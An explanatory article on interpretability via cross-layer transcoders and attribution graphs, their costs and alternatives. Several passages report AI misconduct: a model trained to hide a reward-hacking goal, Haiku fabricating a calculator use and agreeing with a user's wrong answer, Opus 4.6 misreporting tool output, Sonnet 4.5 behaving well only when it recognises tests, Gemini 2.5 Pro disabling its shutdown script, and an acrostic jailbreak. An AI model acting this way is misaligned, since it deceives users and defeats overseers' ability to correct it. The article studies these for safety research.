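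When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons. The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

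The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may lack features for the words Haiku planned, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Haiku plans.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They called it planning only if a feature for a future word both caused the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shaped the earlier words so that they led up to it (backward planning).

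They found both over very short distances. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" if it will say "accountant" next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, "accountant" features helped activate features for saying "an". Removing the features for the planned word lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five on failed examples raised it. Boosting random features didn't help.

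In couplets, by contrast, the Qwen models planned forward but showed little sign of backward planning, in which a planned word shapes the words before it. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added features for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the last word of the second line and kept steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the words they had written without steering as after those written with it. The Haiku model may be better at backward planning, but the evidence for that comes from a few closely studied poems rather than a systematic test like the one on Qwen.

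Other researchers have checked for rhyme planning without a clone. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports training probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on 1,000 couplets. If a model chooses a rhyme before starting the second line, a probe at the line break should predict the rhyme better than one at the next position. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy across layers grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap also grew with size in Qwen and Llama. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

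Steering can test whether a model uses a rhyme planned in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, an SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" was also active on the line break after the first line, but not on the one after the second line, where there was no rhyme left to plan. A similar feature in Llama did not show this pattern.

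Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to put the model's activations into words. Given the activations at the line break in the carrot couplet, the oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit. This is weak evidence of planning, because the oracle could have guessed the rabbit from the carrot. Overall, methods that don't use clones provide good evidence that some models prepare a rhyme before they write the line. The finding that a particular planned word shapes the middle of the line still depends on features from Haiku's clone and on interventions with them.

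### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts had similar structures. Features for "small" and for opposites led to features for "large", while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word to write. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

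They then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, but the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal activation. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Part of the step from opposites to "large" seems to work by redirecting attention, so the graph doesn't explain that part.

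To see whether this held more widely, they compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. Earlier studies had found individual neurons that respond to the same concept in several languages, so clones aren't the only evidence for shared representations. The measured overlap could still be partly a product of the CLT, which may merge or split features differently from the original. English also seems to be Haiku's default, since the shared features for "large" often promoted the English word more directly than its equivalents.

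### Known names and hallucination

Features for known names and known answers suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. The graph for Michael Batkin, an invented person, shows that the "can't answer" features are active by default in any conversation between a user and an assistant. So when asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku says it can't find a record of him.

Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made its reply sound uncertain. But activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to make Haiku decline, and most of the effects required very strong changes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

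The same mechanism helps explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised his name, although it hadn't learned a correct title. Suppressing these features strongly enough made it decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names and shown that these features affect whether a model answers. Another method therefore supports the role of familiarity, but the explanation of the Karpathy error rests on a single example.

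A failed refusal had a different cause. Researchers prompted Haiku to combine the initials of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to comply before it refused. In the graph, separate features promoted the letters, but nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb until Haiku had written the word. Even then, its features for bombs didn't activate the ones for a request to make a bomb. Adding one of these request features on the written word, at ten times the strength it reached later, could make Haiku refuse at once. This worked only when the researchers let attention patterns change, so they couldn't have predicted it from the graph alone.

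### Written reasoning and the actual computation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, but these don't always describe how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. This absence is weaker evidence than a visible mechanism would be, because error nodes or attention could have hidden a calculation.

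In the third example, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find a value that would lead to 4. The real cosine is about 0.76, if the number is in radians, so nobody could have told from 0.8 alone that Haiku had worked backwards.

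Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the user's suggestion, a test that doesn't need a clone. Haiku's reasoning about the cosine consistently arrived at whatever answer the user suggested, while its calculation of the square root stayed correct. This confirms that the suggestion determined the answer. The evidence that Haiku divided by 5 comes from the graph and the interventions. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion.

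Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was also wrong. The explanation described carrying the 1, but the trace showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

### A model with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first gave it documents describing the flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It began to exploit others too. They then trained it further to discourage it from admitting this.

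Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found a feature that fired on text about the flaws. It also fired on all 100 short questions and statements that they formatted as the start of a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. The model had apparently linked the flaws to its role as an assistant, even in conversations where they were irrelevant.

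Suppressing this and related features reduced the behaviour. One supposed flaw was a preference for an extra verse about the poem itself, and suppression lowered the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Another was a preference for telling users to call the emergency services when the topic was the law. After a question about law schools, 42% of the model's answers did this without suppression and 6% with it. The features contributed only weakly to the chocolate behaviour. The model had been rewarded for that behaviour directly and seemed to have a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes came up.

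This was an easier test than a real audit, because the researchers knew what the goal was. Finding nothing in an unfamiliar model would say little about its safety. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and a search finds it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

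or about 8%. The quarter is borrowed from the success rate on ordinary prompts, and the true rate for hidden goals could be much lower. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that a search with present methods could easily miss the computation that matters.

### Replications on open models

Several groups have since traced answers in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed this work and report that it reproduced many of the original findings, though small models tended to show less striking behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen note that graphs for questions that need an intermediate step look similar in Gemma 2 2B and the far larger Claude. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. Human experts worked out the final circuits in that study.

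These replications show that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or software, but they aren't fully independent confirmation because they use the same kind of clone and share its weaknesses. Using a different method, Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show the addition-table features described earlier. The two accounts could be compatible, since each feature could cover a small part of the helix. But anyone who saw only the features would miss the helix's overall shape, and according to the review, transcoders can "shatter" such structures.

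### Memory in AI agents

In the agent memory study mentioned earlier, Mao and colleagues traced how Qwen3 models operate mem0, an open-source system that stores facts from conversations. The models extract facts (write), decide whether to add, update, delete or leave each one (manage), and answer questions from the facts that the system retrieves (read).

They traced 200 examples of each operation in each model, using only cases that the model got right. They then removed the ten features that recurred most often in each operation's graphs and measured how far the probability of the model's answer changed. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from removing random features in the same layers, in percentage points:

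| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.4 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.7 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.4 | 17.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 35.1 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6 | 27 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 41 | 33 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. The order was the same in Gemma, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen. With another memory system, A-MEM, the smallest Qwen model already had a detectable circuit for writing, so the order depends partly on the task's format.

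The near-zero results for the smallest model are harder to interpret. It still recalled 54% of the facts in the full system, so something in it was extracting them. The computation may have been spread over more than ten features, or much of it may have happened in attention, which this test couldn't detect. In the two largest models, removing more features did increase the effect on writing.

In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, the circuits for writing and reading shared a group of late-layer features. Mao and colleagues transplanted the activity of these features between unrelated prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model. This changed 110 of 200 predictions, but never to the answer from the other prompt. The features therefore seem to influence how the model uses the information in its prompt, without carrying the answer.

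The researchers also used the circuits to find which operation had caused a wrong answer. For each failure, they removed the features of one operation at a time as the model answered the question, and blamed the operation whose removal lowered the answer's probability most. This identified the right operation in 76.2% of 193 failures by the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full log. The difference is six cases, which could easily be chance. Some of the labels used to judge both methods came from a language model, which agreed with people 79–84% of the time.

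Strengthening the features to repair failures was much less reliable. It helped slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying the features by five reduced recall from 84% to 22%, but multiplying them by ten raised it to 87%. Such unpredictable results suggest that researchers don't understand the mechanism well.

### Investigations before release

Anthropic used an attribution graph in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, after finding that the model sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model said the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to mislead the user.

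The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question. When it reported the tool's result, attention brought forward both an "ends in 91" feature from that calculation and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output, and the "ends in 91" feature had more influence. After the model wrote 491, deception features did fire, and an activation oracle described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't inserted the number in order to deceive, but that it then recognised its report was misleading.

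Anthropic built this graph from weakly causal crosscoders, a multi-layer relative of SAEs, instead of transcoders. The case therefore shows a use for attribution graphs but is only indirect evidence for the value of clones. Anthropic also describes no intervention to test the explanation. An obvious test would have been to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the question and see whether the model then reported 492.

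In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to want such a test. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find out which edits changed the behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a tool that translates activations into sentences than with the transcript alone. The tools' output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

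Karvonen and colleagues didn't test attribution graphs, which are meant to supply that missing link. They recommend treating causal claims from the tools they did test as "suggestive evidence" and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or activations. They also point out that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. The deception features that fired after the answer in the Opus 4.6 case are therefore poor evidence of why the model gave it.

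## What a clone costs and what it returns

An attribution graph can suggest why a model gave an answer, which few other tools can do. But researchers first have to train a clone many times the size of the original model, then spend hours reading each graph. In 2025 and 2026, two of the labs that had invested most in this kind of research moved much of their effort to other work.

### Why cross-layer transcoders are so large

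Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders, because each feature writes separately to its own layer and every later one. In a model with *L* layers, features in the first layer write to *L* layers, features in the second write to *L* − 1, and so on. The CLT therefore needs

*L* + (*L* − 1) + … + 1 = *L*(*L* + 1)/2

decoder matrices.

Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. Each matrix has 2,048 × 65,536 entries, or about 134 million. With 16 encoders and 136 decoders, the parameters add up as follows:

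| | Encoders | Decoders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 2.1 billion | 18.3 billion | 20.4 billion |
| PLTs | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion |

Llama-3.2-1B itself has about 1.2 billion parameters, so the CLT is some 17 times as large as the model it helps to explain.

For a model with *L* layers, a CLT has (*L* + 3)/4 times as many parameters as a PLT with the same number of features. This ratio rises from 4.75 at 16 layers to almost 21 at 80. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a CLT with 65,536 features per layer would have about 1.8 trillion parameters.

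Memory is the first obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama CLT takes up about 41 gigabytes, roughly half the memory of an H100, a common chip for training AI models. Training needs several times as much, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every parameter. Draye and colleagues therefore divided the features among eight chips. Each chip calculates what its own features contribute to every layer's prediction, and the chips then add up the results. Ameisen and colleagues used the same arrangement and noted that it puts a heavy load on the network connecting the chips. For the same amount of arithmetic, each chip exchanges *L* times as much data as it would for a PLT, because the chips have to combine predictions for all the layers instead of one.

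### What training takes

Draye and colleagues trained their CLT on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, which comes to 136 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed:

| Original model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 300 million | 136 (actual) |
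| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimate) |

Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two estimates imply CLTs of roughly 63 billion and 383 billion parameters. These are more than 20 and 40 times the size of the original models, respectively. The larger run would take 18 times as much computation as the smaller one. More features and more tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the larger original model, because its CLT's features write longer vectors to more layers.

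If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the Llama run would cost about $400 and the run for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma about $11,500. A university group could afford either. But the estimates may be too low for anyone without Anthropic's software, because the same method gives about 21 chip-hours for the Llama run, less than a sixth of what it took. Research groups also rarely get the settings right on the first run.

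Training also requires storage. It uses the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, which researchers usually record in advance to avoid rerunning the original model each time they reuse the text. For the Llama run, this record would have taken about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced it to around 4 terabytes by rounding each number to one byte and compressing the result. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, so the transcoders learned from an approximate copy of the original model's activations.

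A basic implementation wastes most of its arithmetic because the decoders multiply tens of thousands of activations per layer, nearly all of which are zero. Draye and colleagues switch during training to a method that looks up only the decoder vectors of active features. For a CLT as wide as theirs, this is faster once fewer than about 100 features are active, which happened in the first third of training in the Llama run. McDougall and colleagues report that a similar method made the computation for their multi-layer models grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. This doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so memory still limits how deep a model researchers can clone.

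### Whether the extra size pays off

The compute needed to train a CLT could instead train PLTs with several times as many features. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training compute and found that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature took more compute to train, but CLTs made up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The comparison didn't use the faster decoding method, which would have helped CLTs more than PLTs.

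CLTs look like the better choice on these measures, which don't account for the consequences of a wrong explanation. As the hand-built network showed, a CLT can score well by skipping steps that a PLT would represent. Ruling out such shortcuts takes extra experiments, and perhaps a set of PLTs for comparison. Ameisen and colleagues expect other groups to get interesting results with PLTs if those groups find PLTs easier to train.

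They also suggest a way to shrink CLTs, which they had not tried. Each feature currently learns a separate decoder vector for each later layer, but much of the benefit might remain if all features shared one learned transformation between each pair of layers. For Llama-3.2-1B, that transformation would have 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4 million, compared with 134 million for a full decoder.

### Sets that others can reuse

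Most researchers can avoid training transcoders by studying a model that already has them. The largest public collection is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. In their December 2025 announcement, McDougall and colleagues reported more than 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The stored data is 5,500 times the size of the uncompressed record for the Llama run. Both totals include SAEs as well as transcoders, so they overstate what the transcoders alone required.

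Even this collection has CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so a CLT for it would have about 16 times as many parameters as PLTs with the same number of features.

A set of transcoders fits only the model it was trained on. When a developer releases a new version, researchers have to train the transcoders again, though not always from the beginning. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the base models' transcoders and trained them further on conversations. Companies that release a new commercial model every few months have to repeat this training each time.

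### The analyst's time

Researchers can spread the cost of training a clone over every graph they make with it. If the clone of the smaller Gemma 2 model cost $630 and a group used it for 100 graphs, training would add $6.30 to each. Paying a researcher for the hour or two it takes to group and label a graph's features would cost far more. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that understanding one takes considerable time and effort.

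If a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying insight, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each graph takes one to two hours to read, an insight takes four to eight hours of reading on average, plus the time for interventions. Researchers probably abandon some unpromising graphs early, which would lower this figure.

Long reasoning multiplies the work because each graph explains a single token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, a graph of the answer treats those tokens as given, just like the user's question. If the answer depended on a sentence in the reasoning, researchers would need another graph to find out why the model wrote that sentence. Reading a graph for every token at an hour and a half each would take 7,500 hours, about four years of full-time work. Researchers have to pick a few important tokens instead, and they may not know which ones are important until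 they understand the reasoning.

Longer prompts also produce larger graphs. Haiku's CLT has 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 5,000-token prompt has nearly 1.2 million. A complete graph takes one backward pass per active feature, so the longer prompt would need 250 times as many passes, each over 250 times as many tokens. Tracing only the most influential features avoids most of this computation but risks missing others.

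Language models can already label a graph for less than a dollar, so labeling thousands of graphs is affordable. But a person or another model would still have to combine thousands of local explanations into an account of the whole chain of reasoning.

### Google DeepMind's turn to directly useful work

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now starts from an AI safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

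The team gives several reasons. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, its own and other people's. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly. According to the summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. Attribution graphs also take the most work under these conditions.

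The team's experience with SAEs had a large influence. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, that he learned little from the first half of that year. Nobody could say what researchers would be able to do with a lower but still substantial error. The team learned more when it began to test SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at suggesting ideas when researchers didn't know what to look for, but simpler methods worked better once they knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

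This criticism also applies to transcoders. Researchers choose between designs largely by reconstruction error, L0 and replacement score, which don't measure whether the resulting graphs help anyone solve a problem.

A second influence was an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in this model, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering a model this way can itself change its behaviour, so 8% may not be the rate outside tests, but the result showed that the original 0% was unreliable. SAE features did no better than this simple subtraction.

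Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that requesting the next one would lead to its being shut down. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

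The team advises trying such simple methods first and turning to complicated ones only when they fail. It makes an exception for people who already have a trained CLT and can easily generate graphs, and says they should use graphs as a standard tool. On this view, the objection to clones is mostly that they take a lot of work to make, and public sets of clones remove much of that work for the models they cover.

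### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the CLT, followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into readable components, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

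Part of the reason was that the team was spending more of its time investigating why AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading the written reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, will work less often. Researchers will then need tools that read internal activations, but those tools don't have to be clones.

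### Cheaper tools

One alternative is to translate activations into text. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consist of two copies of the original model. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

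Clone models mainly save the reader's time. Two copies of a large model are expensive to train, especially by reinforcement learning, which requires the first copy to write many descriptions. But two copies are still far smaller than a CLT with 20 or 40 times the original's parameters, and the descriptions are sentences anyone can read. Some of the monitors Anthropic now runs on its deployed models are based on tools that translate activations, though Lindsey reports that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

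A lens takes even fewer resources. The Jacobian lens averages, over many positions in a text, how a small change at an intermediate layer affects the model's output, and uses that average to identify which concepts the model is representing there. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the ones that give poor readings. The result is a single matrix per layer. If each matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, a lens for Llama-3.2-1B would have about 67 million parameters, 300 times fewer than the CLT. Cammarata would avoid training a second model by reading the original model's neurons.

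Unlike a graph, translations and lenses don't show how one state led to another. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a tool that translated activations into sentences didn't help predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of DeepMind's approach, adds that nobody can trace a translation back to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the translator may describe thoughts the model never had.

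### The case for continued investment

Some benefits would require a much more complete understanding of a model than simpler tools offer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers now discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them, but that looking inside the model might let them block all of these systematically. He argues that it might also reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has, and make AI usable in fields such as finance, where a few mistakes could do great harm. Current clones are far from providing this understanding. They explain one answer at a time, and in the case of Haiku's refusal of a disguised request, error nodes hid the step that mattered. Amodei's argument is a reason to want better methods, but it doesn't establish whether larger clones are the way to get them.

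One commenter on DeepMind's announcement defended basic research, arguing that researchers are less likely to make major discoveries if they must explain in advance how their work will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have predicted what their theories would change. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether a new line of research is making progress.

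*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection. Methods that aim at understanding take a lot of resources, and if researchers judge them on the same tasks as less demanding methods that ignore a model's insides, they will drop methods that explain the model in favour of whatever scores well. This would be a serious problem if the tasks measured only whether researchers could change a behaviour. But DeepMind's team also allows for tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the result of a new experiment, and a good attribution graph ought to do well on those.

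The strongest practical argument for clones is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for. Before researchers could steer Sonnet 4.5, they had to suspect that it was recognising tests. With Haiku, they could find signs in the graph that the model chose its rhymes in advance without suspecting it first. DeepMind's team counts the discovery of planning among the successes of such methods.

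Researchers could test how often this is worth the compute. They could train models with hidden goals, give some investigators attribution graphs and others only tools that need less compute, and compare how many goals each group found per hour. Unlike the researchers who traced the hidden goal with a CLT, these investigators would have to start without knowing the answer. The result would also depend on whether the group using graphs had to train the clone itself. That group might easily find more goals per hour in a model with public transcoders, but fewer in a new model, for which it would first have to train a CLT.

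## Using the original's neurons or a model trained to be sparse instead

Instead of training a clone, researchers can trace an answer through the original model's neurons, or train a language model to be sparse so that its parts are easy to read from the start. Neurons need no extra training, and they belong to the model people actually use, so Nanda's objection to clones doesn't apply to them. Training a model to be sparse allows more complete explanations than using a clone, but so far only for small models and simple tasks.

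### Tracing through neurons

Most current models have gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream instead of one. If the readings are *g* and *u*, the neuron's activation is

*a* = σ(*g*) · *u*

where σ(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is far below zero. Since *u* can be negative, the activation can be too. Researchers therefore often treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, which Cammarata calls poles.

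In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs underrated neurons. Those comparisons usually used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as the baseline. No nonlinearity acts on these entries one at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with any of them. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, they could explain the same behaviour with circuits about 100 times smaller.

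They also changed how they scored each neuron's contribution. Their method, RelP, works backward through a model with frozen attention patterns and normalisation denominators, much like a local replacement model, but keeps the original MLP layers. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, σ(*g*) and *u*, and RelP gives each half the credit for the result. If σ(*g*) is 2 and *u* is 3, the activation is 6. Setting either one to zero would remove all 6, so giving each full credit would add up to 12, while giving each half adds up to the correct total of 6.

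Researchers tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of this preference, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. SAE features gave circuits of about the same size. Both tests used the original model, so the result doesn't depend on a clone's accuracy. But the 200 neurons explain only why the model chose one form of the verb over the other. Neurons that do the same thing for singular and plural subjects hardly change when set to their averages, so the method leaves them out of the circuit.

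Arora and colleagues also repeated the test on the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. Neuron graphs need no error nodes for the MLP layers unless researchers discard some of the neurons. The graphs still take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to a particular word.

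### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that transcoder graphs and neuron graphs often contained nearly the same units. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because random directions in the residual stream are nearly perpendicular.

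A gated neuron reads two directions, but it behaves almost as if it read only one when it fires strongly. At that point σ(*g*) is roughly *g*, so the activation is roughly *g* · *u*. A small change in the input then changes the activation by

*u* · (change in *g*) + *g* · (change in *u*)

If *g* and *u* are about the same size, the neuron responds to the sum of its two directions when *u* is positive, and to their difference when *u* is negative. So each pole has its own reading direction to compare with a transcoder feature.

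Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of the active features in the second half of the layers. In seven of the 13, they made up more than half of those active features. Neuron features can also strongly affect the answer. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copied these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

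To find out whether the other features correspond to anything in the original model, they trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 94% of neuron features had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with roughly 9% of the rest. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. The features that weren't copies of neurons also tended to stay fairly close to their random starting directions, which suggests that many other directions would have worked about as well.

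JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,000 features, trained with Anthropic's tanh penalty, had about 13,000 neuron features, but 67,000 of its features recurred in a second run, so at least 54,000 recurring features were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which weaken their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original, especially since Anthropic's clones also use JumpReLU.

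Their other main test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original's. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. This test used a JumpReLU transcoder, so features of this type may recur from run to run and still capture little about how the layer responds to small changes. The test favours copies of neurons, because the original's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. That Jacobian may also include the accidental interference that Olah would leave out of an explanation.

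Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model from pruned neurons. It beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on reconstruction error, and gave similar results across several model families. The replacement model relies on a learned linear map in each layer. Without these maps, the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the layers' outputs worse than a constant prediction would have. Each map has about 6.6 million weights, compared with 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features.

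They also looked briefly at two public CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a neuron in its own layer. This fits the concern that CLTs move computation into earlier layers, but a feature that combined computation the original model really does repeat across layers might also look unlike any single neuron.

### Where transcoders have the advantage

Transcoders were much better than neurons at isolating specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished passages containing the phrase from passages containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in practically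 none for neurons.

The advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In Qwen3 4B, a transcoder trained to have both broad and narrow features succeeded for 21.7% of the phrases, while an ordinary TopK transcoder succeeded for 2.6%. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B succeeded for 20.1%. Gemma is a mixture of experts, so its MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore has many more neurons to divide the phrases among.

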